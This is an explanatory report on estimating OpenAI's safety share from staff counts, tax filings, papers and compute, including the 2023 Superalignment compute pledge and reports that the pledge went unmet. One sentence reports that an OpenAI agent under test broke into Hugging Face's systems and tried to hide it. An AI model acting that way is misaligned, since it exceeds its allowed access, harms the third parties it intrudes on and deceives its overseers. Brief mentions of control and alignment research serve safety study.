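# Measuring OpenAI's safety investment through headcount, publications and compute

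## What a safety share measures, and what OpenAI promised

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders warned at its launch that AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly. But the company publishes no regular figures for how much of its staff, research or computing power goes into preventing such damage. Outsiders have estimated the amounts from leaks, staff profiles, counts of published papers and a few company statements.

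These estimates are relevant to an ongoing dispute. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That allegation is hard to check without some measure of where OpenAI's resources go.

The usual measure is a *safety share*, the fraction of a company's staff, papers or compute that goes to safety. (Compute means processing work on specialised chips, which can be measured in operations, chip-hours or money.) People disagree about both the numerator, which depends on what counts as safety work, and the denominator, which depends on the total chosen. For OpenAI, even the number of employees is uncertain by a factor of about two, and for some years by a factor of four.

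### Narrow and broad safety

In the narrow sense, safety means *AGI safety*, the work of keeping future, highly capable AI systems under human control and free of catastrophic effects. OpenAI described the field roughly this way in its early years. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for the company, described AI safety as essentially the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable. He listed it separately from OpenAI's work on public policy, new algorithms, research tools and a project to beat human champions at the video game Dota 2.

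The broad sense covers AGI safety plus misuse prevention, content moderation, security, user protection and policy. OpenAI's recent language fits this sense better. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the company must prevent catastrophic harm but also minimise local harms and avoid corrosive effects on society. He mentioned technical alignment, research on making AI systems do what people intend, as one part of a wider strategy that includes society-wide defences against new pathogens and help securing open-source software.

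There is a good case for the narrow count, but it is hard to apply. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to fight fraud and abuse just to keep its product usable, so the size of its moderation staff is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. But some security work is also AGI safety work. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. An engineer who works on containing such an agent is doing both security and AGI safety in the strictest sense. Anyone who sorts employees by job title will probably count that engineer only as security staff.

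### Staff, compute and publications

Staff and compute are inputs to safety work, and publications are the part of its output that a company chooses to release. Safety work can fail even when its share of staff, compute or publications is high.

Headcount is the easiest input to estimate from outside, because people describe their jobs on public profiles. It shows roughly how many people a company pays to do something, but not how many hours they spend on it, so a researcher who spends one day a week on safety counts as either one person or nobody. It also leaves out hired outside help. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database on AI companies, cautions that firms differ in what they outsource, so a staff count is an inexact guide to how much labour each one uses. For example, ITPro reported that under OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, four outside organisations (Apollo Research,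 METR, Transluce and Goodfire) will assess its models with deep access to its internal systems. None of their staff will appear on OpenAI's payroll.

Compute may matter more than headcount because it costs more. A press report quoted in Epoch AI's records says OpenAI projected spending $416 million on computing and data in 2022, and $89 million on staff. Headcount therefore tracks the smaller budget. But only the company can measure who uses its chips, and it can choose whether the total is all its chips, the chips it uses for research, or the chips it had under contract on a certain date. A percentage without a stated total can easily mislead. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the extra compute its new monitoring uses, which is different from a promise to give safety a fifth of the company's compute.

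Publication counts are easy to verify because anyone can download the papers and count them again, but the company decides what to publish. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it published most of its AI research, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and that it expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to grow in importance. Suppose a laboratory publishes 100 papers a year, 10 of them on safety. If it then withholds 50 of the other papers, the safety share of its publications rises from 10% to 20% without any more safety research. If the share of safety papers at OpenAI rose, one would first need to check whether the company was publishing less of its other research.

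### A worked example

A hypothetical company has 1,000 staff, including 250 researchers. Thirty people work on AGI safety, all of them researchers, and another 120 work on preventing misuse and protecting users.

| Safety staff counted | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (AGI safety) | 1,000 (all staff) | 3% |
| 30 (AGI safety) | 250 (researchers) | 12% |
| 150 (AGI safety, misuse and user protection) | 1,000 (all staff) | 15% |

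Every row is correct. A critic of the company could quote 3% and its press office 15%, and neither would have made anything up. (Dividing 150 by 250 to get 60% would be a real mistake, since most of the people on top would be missing from the total underneath.)

The choice of total also affects the trend. If the company hires 1,000 salespeople and changes nothing else, AGI safety falls from 3% of all staff to 1.5% but stays at 12% of researchers. The fall matters to readers interested in the purpose of the whole firm, but the share of researchers is a better measure of whether research on making models safe keeps up with research on making them more capable. However, outsiders find researchers even harder to count than employees.

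### How many people work at OpenAI

OpenAI does not publish a yearly headcount. A stock-market listing would normally require it to disclose one, but the company filed for its listing confidentially in June 2026, as the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* indicates. In September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because its safety work had to get further first, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026).

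The oldest headcount, 52 for 2016, is also the most reliable. Epoch AI took it from the non-profit's tax return, which counts everyone employed during the calendar year, so fewer people may have been employed on any single day.

The best evidence for later years is press reporting. OpenAI had 375 full-time employees soon after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Victor and Holmes in *OpenAI Is Making Headlines. It’s Also Seeding Talent Across Silicon Valley*. The Information reported 770 in late 2023. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, recalled that the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during his one year there (Dataconomy, 2025). Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported more than 3,000 in November 2025. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI planned to almost double its headcount that year (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost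 double its headcount this year, FT says*), from 4,500 employees to 8,000 (Longterm Wiki, 2026, *OpenAI — Headcount*).

A competing series of headcounts comes from firms that compile data from public professional profiles. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) gives OpenAI 3,124 employees in the last quarter of 2023, about four times the reported 770. For 2017 to 2021, there is little headcount data beyond timelines on marketing websites, such as those of Mortensen (2024) and Gomega.

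| Year | Tax return or press report | Who gives that figure | Revelio Labs, fourth quarter | Mortensen | Gomega |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 52 | Epoch AI | – | 25 | – |
| 2017 | – | – | – | 45 | – |
| 2018 | – | – | – | 80 | 52 |
| 2019 | – | – | – | 150 | 100 |
| 2020 | – | – | – | 250 | 120 |
| 2021 | – | – | – | 300 | 220 |
| 2022 | 375 (early 2023) | Victor and Holmes | 2,360 (implied by its 2023 growth figure) | 375 | 335 |
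| 2023 | 770 (late in the year) | The Information | 3,124 | 770 | – |
| 2024 | about 1,000 (mid-year) | Dataconomy | 4,725 | 3,531 | – |
| 2025 | more than 3,000 (November) | Palazzolo and Muppidi | 7,450 | – | – |
| 2026 | 4,500 (March) | Tetley, from the *Financial Times* | 10,021 (second quarter) | – | – |

The marketing timelines deserve little trust. Mortensen lists 25 people for 2016, less than half the number on the tax return. Gomega lists 52 for 2018, which looks like the 2016 tax figure assigned to the wrong year. Mortensen's series also jumps from 770 to 3,531 in a single year. The higher number is close to Revelio's 3,493 for early 2024, so the most likely explanation is that the timeline switches from press reports to profile data, and that much of the apparent growth comes from the switch.

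Commercial data firms also give conflicting headcounts for OpenAI. Clay's *OpenAI* lists 5,527 employees for June 2025. For July, Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025) lists 2,659 in total and, on the same page, 5,012 in New York alone, while SQ Magazine's *How Many People Work At OpenAI?* cites about 6,400. French-Owen recalled 3,000 for the same summer.

Revelio Labs does not state whom its profile-based count of 10,021 includes, and its breakdown is odd. It classifies the company as a financial services firm and names it as OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit. A separate entry, Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* (2025), lists another 464 people at the operating company. Of the 10,021, Revelio places 427 in South Asia, at a median salary of $13,000, and 682 in Northern Europe, at $125,000. By contrast, OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 employees in 2025 and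 paid them an average of almost £791,000 each in salary alone, according to a calculation in Dagens PS. The two sets of figures differ in date and territory, averages run higher than medians, and Revelio may estimate pay badly. Still, it seems likely that many of the profiles belong to people OpenAI does not employ, whether contractors, former staff who never updated their page, or users who write "OpenAI" because they build on its software. Epoch AI looks for reports of full-time permanent staff and leaves out part-time data contractors.

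Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, has published its listing documents, which can be used to test both kinds of source. It reported about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) gives 1,341 for the end of 2024, which is 43% too many. It gives 4,747 for June 2026, and if Anthropic had kept growing at that quarter's pace, it would have had about 5,500 employees by the end of September, within 4% of the filed number. The profile method was therefore much too high when the company was small, but fairly accurate later. Press figures can be too low. Palazzolo (2026), in *Anthropic*, gave around 3,000 employees in May 2026, but the company is unlikely to have added 2,300 more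 by September, so the figure was probably old. Epoch AI warns that a staff count may already be months old when it is published.

For OpenAI in 2023, the reported headcount of 770 is much more reliable. News organisations used it that November, when more than 700 employees threatened to leave with Altman after the board dismissed him, and an error of several thousand would have been hard to miss. For 2026, the reported 4,500 may be somewhat out of date, but Revelio's first-quarter figure of 8,532 is hard to believe because it already exceeds the 8,000 that OpenAI was planning to reach by December.

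Any safety share depends on which headcount is used. A team of 30 would have been 3.9% of OpenAI's staff in late 2023 on the press figure and 1% on Revelio's. The two headcounts also grew at different rates, so between late 2023 and March 2026 a safety team would have had to grow almost sixfold to keep its share of the reported headcount, but less than threefold to keep its share of Revelio's.

A subtler error is to mix the two kinds of source in one fraction. In late 2025 The Information found about 630 people on LinkedIn who listed OpenAI as their current employer and had once worked for Meta, and put them at about 20% of roughly 3,000 employees. The 630 came from profiles and the 3,000 from reporting. Measured against Revelio's profile-based total of 7,450, the same people make up 8%. Estimates of safety staff that start from LinkedIn have the same problem. Revelio's data can't resolve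 it, because the only categories are engineering, sales and marketing, and finance and operations. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, uses Revelio's data among other sources and counts only 672 technical workers at OpenAI, while Revelio's own breakdown has 3,104 people in engineering. ETO notes that its counts may omit recent hires.

### What OpenAI committed itself to

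Judging OpenAI against its own targets would avoid some of these disputes, but its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) set none. It said that funders had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years, but it did not earmark any of the money for safety. Its concrete commitments were about openness. The founders would strongly encourage researchers to publish, share any patents with the world, and collaborate freely with other institutions.

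OpenAI's founding announcement mentioned safety only through the adverb "safely". The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the text Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of publication. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's website ends the sentence at "as possible", without "safely". OpenAI was more explicit in its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, where Fortune (2026) found it had stated that it wanted to help the world build safe AI technology, again without giving a figure.

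OpenAI made stronger commitments in its 2018 Charter. It committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt that research. It also promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The only number in the Charter is the typical trigger for this promise, a better-than-even chance that the rival project would succeed within two years.

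One can read "the research required" as more demanding than any percentage. If the problem turned out to need half the company, OpenAI would have to commit half the company, whereas a fixed share could let it stop too early. Nobody knows how much research the problem requires, though, so nobody can tell in a given year whether OpenAI is keeping such a promise. But OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. On that argument, spending on stronger models also serves the mission, and a low safety share does not breach the Charter.

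Later statements of principle are no more specific. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI called for independent audits before the release of new systems. It also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows, but it did not propose a rate. Altman wrote in 2026 that OpenAI would make "significant use" of its Foundation's resources to deal with new risks, but he did not give an amount.

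Some recent pledges specify an amount. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence for organisations that protect critical services, as The Straits Times reported. The sum covers training, technical support and subsidised access to OpenAI's own tools, so its real cost to OpenAI depends partly on the prices the company sets. Two months later, in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, OpenAI pledged $2 million to an outside research network. Both pledges count as safety in the broad sense, but OpenAI did not state either as a share of a larger total. Of all these commitments, only the July 2023 promise specified a share, which was 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, for aligning AI systems much smarter than people.

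## Staff, spending and papers, 2016 to 2021

OpenAI was still a charity five years before it promised a share of its compute to safety. Most American charities have to file a public yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. The form lists total spending, total pay, the number of employees and the pay of the best-paid people. For 2016 to 2018 the returns cover OpenAI's whole operation, which makes them a much better denominator for a safety share than staff profiles. The numerator is harder to establish because one has to work it out from researchers' names and paper bylines.

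### What the tax returns show

The 2016 return comes from Siviq, a website that republishes charity tax data, and the 2018 return comes from Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. Total spending for every year comes from *Openai Inc* by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. The 2017 pay bill comes from OpenAI's own form, and that year's cloud bill comes from EncycloReader, a mirror of Wikipedia. Headcount and pay for 2019 come from OpenAI's return for that year, and those for 2020 come from OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

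| Year | Employed at any time in the year | Total spending | Pay | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 52 | $11.2 million | $7.1 million | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | – | $28.7 million | $15.8 million | $7.9 million |
| 2018 | 113 | $51.5 million | $15.4 million | $30.6 million |
| 2019 | 125 | $3.3 million | $0.6 million | – |
| 2020 | 11 | $13.0 million | $0.9 million | – |
| 2021 | – | $1.4 million | – | – |

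The count of 113 for 2018 is well above what either marketing timeline lists for that year.

Form 990 sorts spending by kind, such as wages or rent, and by function (programmes, management or fundraising). Spending on AI safety research and spending on teaching software to play Dota 2 both fall under programmes. OpenAI could have separated them where the form requires a charity to describe its three largest programmes and give the cost of each. But in 2016, 2018 and 2020, OpenAI described only one programme and assigned all its programme spending to that one.

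OpenAI's descriptions of its accomplishments do not consistently reflect its safety work. For 2016 it listed "building a safety team" alongside research papers, a conference and a software toolkit. For 2018 it listed the Charter, a robot hand, its Dota 2 results and testimony to Congress, but no safety research, although its staff published at least two safety papers that year.

Even if OpenAI had reported safety spending separately, the figure might not have been very accurate. In 2018 it charged 21.6% each of its wages, rent, payroll taxes, travel and depreciation to management, probably because its accountants applied one ratio to everything and did not track how individual employees spent their time. The 2018 return does rule out large payments to outside safety groups, since OpenAI made no grants and the only three contractors it paid more than $100,000 were two law firms and a security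 company.

The returns also show how quickly the safety share can fall even if nobody leaves. Suppose ten people worked on safety in both 2016 and 2018, each at the average employee cost, which was about $136,000 in both years.

| Hypothetical team of ten | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of employees | 19% | 9% |
| Their pay as a share of all spending | 12% | 3% |

Their share of spending falls further than their share of staff because spending on cloud computing grew thirteenfold in those two years, while pay only doubled. The table assigns none of the cloud bill to the ten people. If they had used a tenth of it in 2018, their share of spending would have been about 9%. In such a small organisation, one salary can also distort a share based on pay. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million in 2016, more than a quarter of its pay bill.

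After 2018 the returns are nearly useless for this purpose. In 2019 OpenAI moved its research into OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company controlled by the charity. According to ProPublica, the charity paid Sutskever and his fellow founder Greg Brockman $29,167 each that year, equal to two months of the $175,000 each had earned in 2018. Related companies paid them the rest. Many of their colleagues probably moved at about the same time and would still be counted among the 125 employees on that year's return. ProPublica also lists ordinary wages for 2019 as minus $1.3 million. OpenAI explained in its California filing for 2020 that OpenAI LP had to reimburse the charity for some research costs, which may be why the figure is negative.

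For 2020, OpenAI's charity listed the language model GPT-3 among the achievements of a programme that cost $10.9 million. Grants made up $10.3 million of that, leaving about $0.6 million, so OpenAI LP must have paid for GPT-3. Dividing a safety budget by the charity's spending after 2018 therefore gives a meaningless number.

### The first safety team

OpenAI did not state the size of the team it built in 2016. The best description from the time is Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), which explains why the grant-maker was giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director.

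This grant should not be counted as safety spending, because OpenAI could use general support for anything. At $10 million a year, it equalled 35% of OpenAI's spending in 2017. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI, which puts the safety share below half in March 2017 but does not show how far below. The statement is fairly credible because Open Philanthropy had no reason to play down OpenAI's safety work. Its case for the grant rested on influencing OpenAI's approach to safety, OpenAI staff reviewed the page before publication, and Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher, Dario Amodei.

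Open Philanthropy named two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also advised it on technical questions. Amodei had come from Google in mid-2016 to lead OpenAI's safety research, and Christiano worked on training AI systems from human judgements. Two people would be 4% of the 52 employees in the 2016 return. That share is a minimum because Open Philanthropy named them to disclose its personal ties, not to list the whole team.

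OpenAI's safety staff in these years were technical researchers and, in a broad count, a policy group. OpenAI had no mass-market product, so it had little need for moderators or fraud teams. That began to change in 2020, when it opened GPT-3 to selected developers and, according to its tax return, reviewed every app before launch. The reviewers count as safety staff only in a broad count.

Job titles don't reliably show who belonged to the team. By 2018 OpenAI's return listed Amodei as a research director, and he later helped lead the work on large language models, but he was still publishing on safety. A count could reasonably include him, exclude him or count him as half, and with 113 employees, each person changed the team's share of staff by almost a percentage point. Similarly, ProPublica's copy of the 2020 return lists Amanda Askell as policy staff, under the name Amanda MacAskill,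 but she had co-written a paper on AI alignment the year before.

### Papers, and who wrote them

The papers are easier to check than the staff list, although credit for them can be misleading. The wiki *Timeline of AI safety* lists both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and an acceleration in OpenAI's safety work under 2016. Google researchers led that paper, and John Schulman was its only OpenAI author. Amodei and Christiano were also authors, but neither had joined OpenAI yet.

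The list below covers the main technical safety papers by OpenAI staff over the next five years. It leaves out policy reports and most research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

- June 2017: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, written with DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. From about 900 such choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.
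- May 2018: *AI Safety via Debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner, in the hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer.
- October 2018: *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei. A system learns a hard task by breaking it into easier ones.
- February 2019: *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell. They argued that methods like debate depend on how people reason, and that researchers should test this on people first.
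- September 2019: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and seven colleagues, who applied the 2017 method to the language model GPT-2.
- November 2019: *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei, who tested whether a system can avoid dangerous actions while it is still learning.
- September 2020: *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, by Nisan Stiennon and eight colleagues.
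- September 2021: *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, by Jeff Wu and six colleagues.
- September 2021: *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wrote it with two researchers from Oxford.

One can object to counting several of these papers as safety research. Training on human feedback makes a model do what people want, which is the aim of alignment research, but it also makes the model a better product. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT. Counting only work with no commercial use would remove at least three papers from the list. That seems too strict for this period, because researchers had published the method as safety research years before OpenAI had a commercial chatbot, though the objection is stronger for later years.

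Dividing the number of authors by the headcount in the tax filings gives a rough share of staff working on safety. The two papers from 2018 have four authors, or 3.5% of 113 employees if all four were on the payroll. The three from 2019 have eleven, or 9% of 125. Without Amodei and Alec Radford, the lead author on GPT-2, the 2019 figure is 7%. The rise from 2018 to 2019 is probably smaller than it looks, since experiments on language models need more people than a paper about debate. Counting authors also misses safety staff who wrote none of these papers, such as Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability and was on the charity's payroll in 2019. It also counts anyone who helped with a single paper as a full member of the team.

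Larks, a pseudonymous forum author outside OpenAI, has reviewed this output every year since 2016 in a survey meant to help donors choose between organisations working on AI safety. For the 2020 edition, *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks judged what each organisation had produced that year and compared it with the organisation's budget. This method suits a small charity that does only safety research, but it does not work for OpenAI, because the only public budget also paid for robots and Dota 2.

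The reviews are still a useful check on whether people outside OpenAI regarded a paper as safety research when it came out, before anyone had an interest in reclassifying it. They are less useful for measuring a trend. Larks added organisations and read more widely in 2018, so a longer list in a later year may only reflect a more thorough search. The reviews also cover only safety research, so they can't be used to calculate safety's share of everything OpenAI published.

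### The departures to Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving and that he and a handful of colleagues planned a new project, which became Anthropic. Seven of the people who founded it in 2021 had worked at or with OpenAI: Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Others, including Amanda Askell, followed over the next months, so seven is a minimum for the number who left.

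The seven had worked on a mix of safety, policy and model scaling, although people often describe their departure as OpenAI losing its safety team. Five of them (Dario Amodei, Brown, Clark, Kaplan and McCandlish) co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which had 31 authors. Only Dario Amodei also co-wrote the 2020 paper on summaries, OpenAI's largest alignment project at the time. He and Olah were the clearest losses to safety research on a narrow count. A broad count would add Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and Daniela Amodei, its vice-president of safety and policy. The other three had mainly worked on building larger models and measuring how models improve with size.

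How much the safety share fell therefore depends on how you classify the seven. If OpenAI had 150 staff and 15 worked on safety, the share would be 10%.

| Of the seven who left, number counted as safety staff | Safety share afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 7.7% |
| 7 | 5.6% |

The last row fits the popular account, but it counts GPT-3's lead author as safety staff. One argument for doing so is that some of the founders believed powerful models could be made safe only by working on powerful models, and saw their research on scale as part of that effort. But by the same reasoning, much of OpenAI's other research would also count as safety, and the safety share would be high both before and after they left.

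Christiano left separately in early 2021 to start the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind at about the same time to lead alignment research. The group working on human feedback otherwise stayed largely intact for most of the year. Seven people wrote the September 2021 paper on summarising books. Six of them, including Christiano, had also co-written the 2020 paper on summaries, and the seventh was Leike. OpenAI kept its alignment team, despite losing senior people and much of its interpretability expertise. The effect of the departures on headcount cannot be stated exactly, because the last tax return with a usable headcount is for 2019.

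### Was the early share high?

There is little evidence that OpenAI began with a large safety team. A narrow safety share of 20% in 2018 would have required about 23 people, but only four appear in that year's papers. For 2018 and 2019, a narrow share of between 4% and 10% of staff fits the evidence best. The upper end allows for people who don't appear in the papers, and a broad count that included the policy group would be higher.

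Percentages from this period are also sensitive to small changes in headcount. In 2016 one hire moved a team's share of staff by about two points, so three hires could raise it from 4% to 10%. In March 2026, when OpenAI had 4,500 employees, the same increase would have required 270 hires.

Even a respectable percentage of OpenAI's budget did not buy much safety research. DeepMind spent $442 million in 2017, according to EncycloReader, about 15 times as much as OpenAI. If each had put 5% into safety, DeepMind would have spent $22 million and OpenAI $1.4 million.

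Safety's share of compute was probably lower than its share of staff. Cloud computing made up 59% of OpenAI's spending in 2018, and that summer OpenAI rented 128,000 processors to train its Dota 2 system. The debate paper's main experiment needed far less compute because it used small images of handwritten digits.

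## The 2023 promise of 20% of compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to *superintelligence alignment*, the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the commitment and a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that had four years to solve the core of the problem.

Even good researchers could not get far on this plan without a lot of compute. The team hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale that research up. To build it, the team would have to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, search the models automatically for problem behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests caught them.

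### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI stated the commitment twice in the same post. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating the 20% "to this effort". Further down, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. There it called the new team its chief bet on basic research, but said it expected many teams to contribute.

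"Secured to date" refers to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 and excludes whatever it bought later. According to Epoch AI, even in 2024 OpenAI owned few AI chips and rented from cloud companies, so "secured" presumably meant under contract. The amount is unclear because OpenAI did not say how many chips any such contracts covered or for how many months.

The phrase "over the next four years" is also ambiguous. It most naturally describes when OpenAI would use the compute, but it could also go with "secured", in which case the 20% would apply to all the compute OpenAI had lined up until mid-2027. The South China Morning Post kept the ambiguity when it reported that the 20% applied to the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Either way, OpenAI set no schedule, so it could have used most of the compute in the first year or in the last.

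OpenAI was also unclear about who could use the compute. The opening paragraph seems to reserve it for the new team, but the later paragraph suggests that other teams could use it too, provided they worked on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and similar risks. That suggests the 20% was for AGI safety in the narrow sense.

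Many readers missed that the 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had already secured when it made the promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* correctly described it as 20% of "today's secured computing power". But Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14*, a newsletter written by specialists, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Leike used the same shorthand when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

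### How much 20% could mean

The readings differ by a large factor because OpenAI's compute was growing fast. Suppose a company has secured 100 chip-years of compute, where a chip-year is one chip running for one year. Over the next four years it uses 100, 200, 400 and then 800 chip-years, or 1,500 in total.

| Reading of "20%" | Chip-years for alignment | Share of all compute used in the four years |
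|---|---|---|
| A single budget, equal to a fifth of the 100 chip-years | 20 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the original 100 chips, reserved for all four years | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of each year's use | 300 | 20% |

Someone who expects a fifth of each year's use expects 15 times as much compute as the company would provide under a single budget. Reserved chips also quickly become a smaller share of the total, with 20 chips making up 20% of the company's compute in the first year but 2.5% in the fourth.

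OpenAI's wording best fits a fixed amount of compute, either a single budget or a set of reserved chips. OpenAI would have had no reason to write "secured to date" if it had meant a fifth of all the compute it would use. So the promise was probably much smaller than most people assumed, and OpenAI could have corrected the newsletters and newspapers that got it wrong.

A single budget is also very hard to check before it runs out. The company in the example could provide one chip-year in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 in the fourth. Alignment would get 0.25% of the company's compute in the third year, and the company would still be keeping its promise. Such a schedule is defensible if the plan is to build an automated researcher and then run many copies of it, since most of the compute is needed at the end. But the people building it would need to know that the compute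 was coming.

### *Fortune*'s investigation

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, *Fortune*, 21 May 2024) reported that the team never got the computing power it was promised. By then both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Kahn relied on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested OpenAI shares, or both. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested shares from former staff who criticised it in public, although Altman said it had never done so and was changing the paperwork.

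OpenAI allocated compute through a budget it reassessed every quarter. The sources told Kahn that the team's share of this budget was far below 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

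According to one source, OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20%. Nobody told the team whether it meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The last two schedules treat the promise as a single budget spread over the four years.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortages began. Five said access got worse after the board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Sutskever did not return to work after Altman came back, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortages had been there from the start. The team published research that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

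Kahn's account is strongest on what the team asked for and what it received, because the sources could see both directly. They risked money by talking, and their disagreement about dates suggests they were not repeating an agreed story. Some may have resented how the team ended, but resentment is a poor explanation for six people describing the same refused requests.

The comparison with 20% is less certain. All the sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. But Kahn gave no figure for the team's compute or for OpenAI's total, and people who know one team well may not know how many chips the whole company has contracted for. The finding is also consistent with OpenAI being on schedule under one reading of the promise. The team lasted a little over ten months of the planned 48. If OpenAI had treated the 20% as a single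 budget and spread it evenly over that period, it would have been on schedule after giving the team about 4% of the July 2023 compute by the time the team closed.

If OpenAI meant to reserve a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023 for the team, Kahn's sources describe a clear breach of that promise. If it intended to provide them more slowly, it apparently never told the researchers who were supposed to plan their work around that schedule.

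### Leike's resignation and the replies

Leike had already complained about compute under his own name, four days before Kahn's article. CNN (2024) quoted his remark that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and found it harder and harder to get its research done. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time "until we reached a breaking point". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months.

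Leike's statement is the best single piece of evidence about the team's compute, because he ran the team and signed the statement. But he gave no amounts, and "sometimes" allows for periods when the team had enough. Every research group at an AI company probably wants more chips than it gets, so a shortage alone does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

Leike also wrote that OpenAI should spend much more of its "bandwidth" on security, monitoring, preparedness, robustness to attack, confidentiality, alignment and the effects of AI on society. His complaint therefore covered OpenAI's safety effort broadly, as well as his own team's compute. That counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI neglected his team only because it was funding safety generously elsewhere, although "bandwidth" could mean staff and management attention as much as compute.

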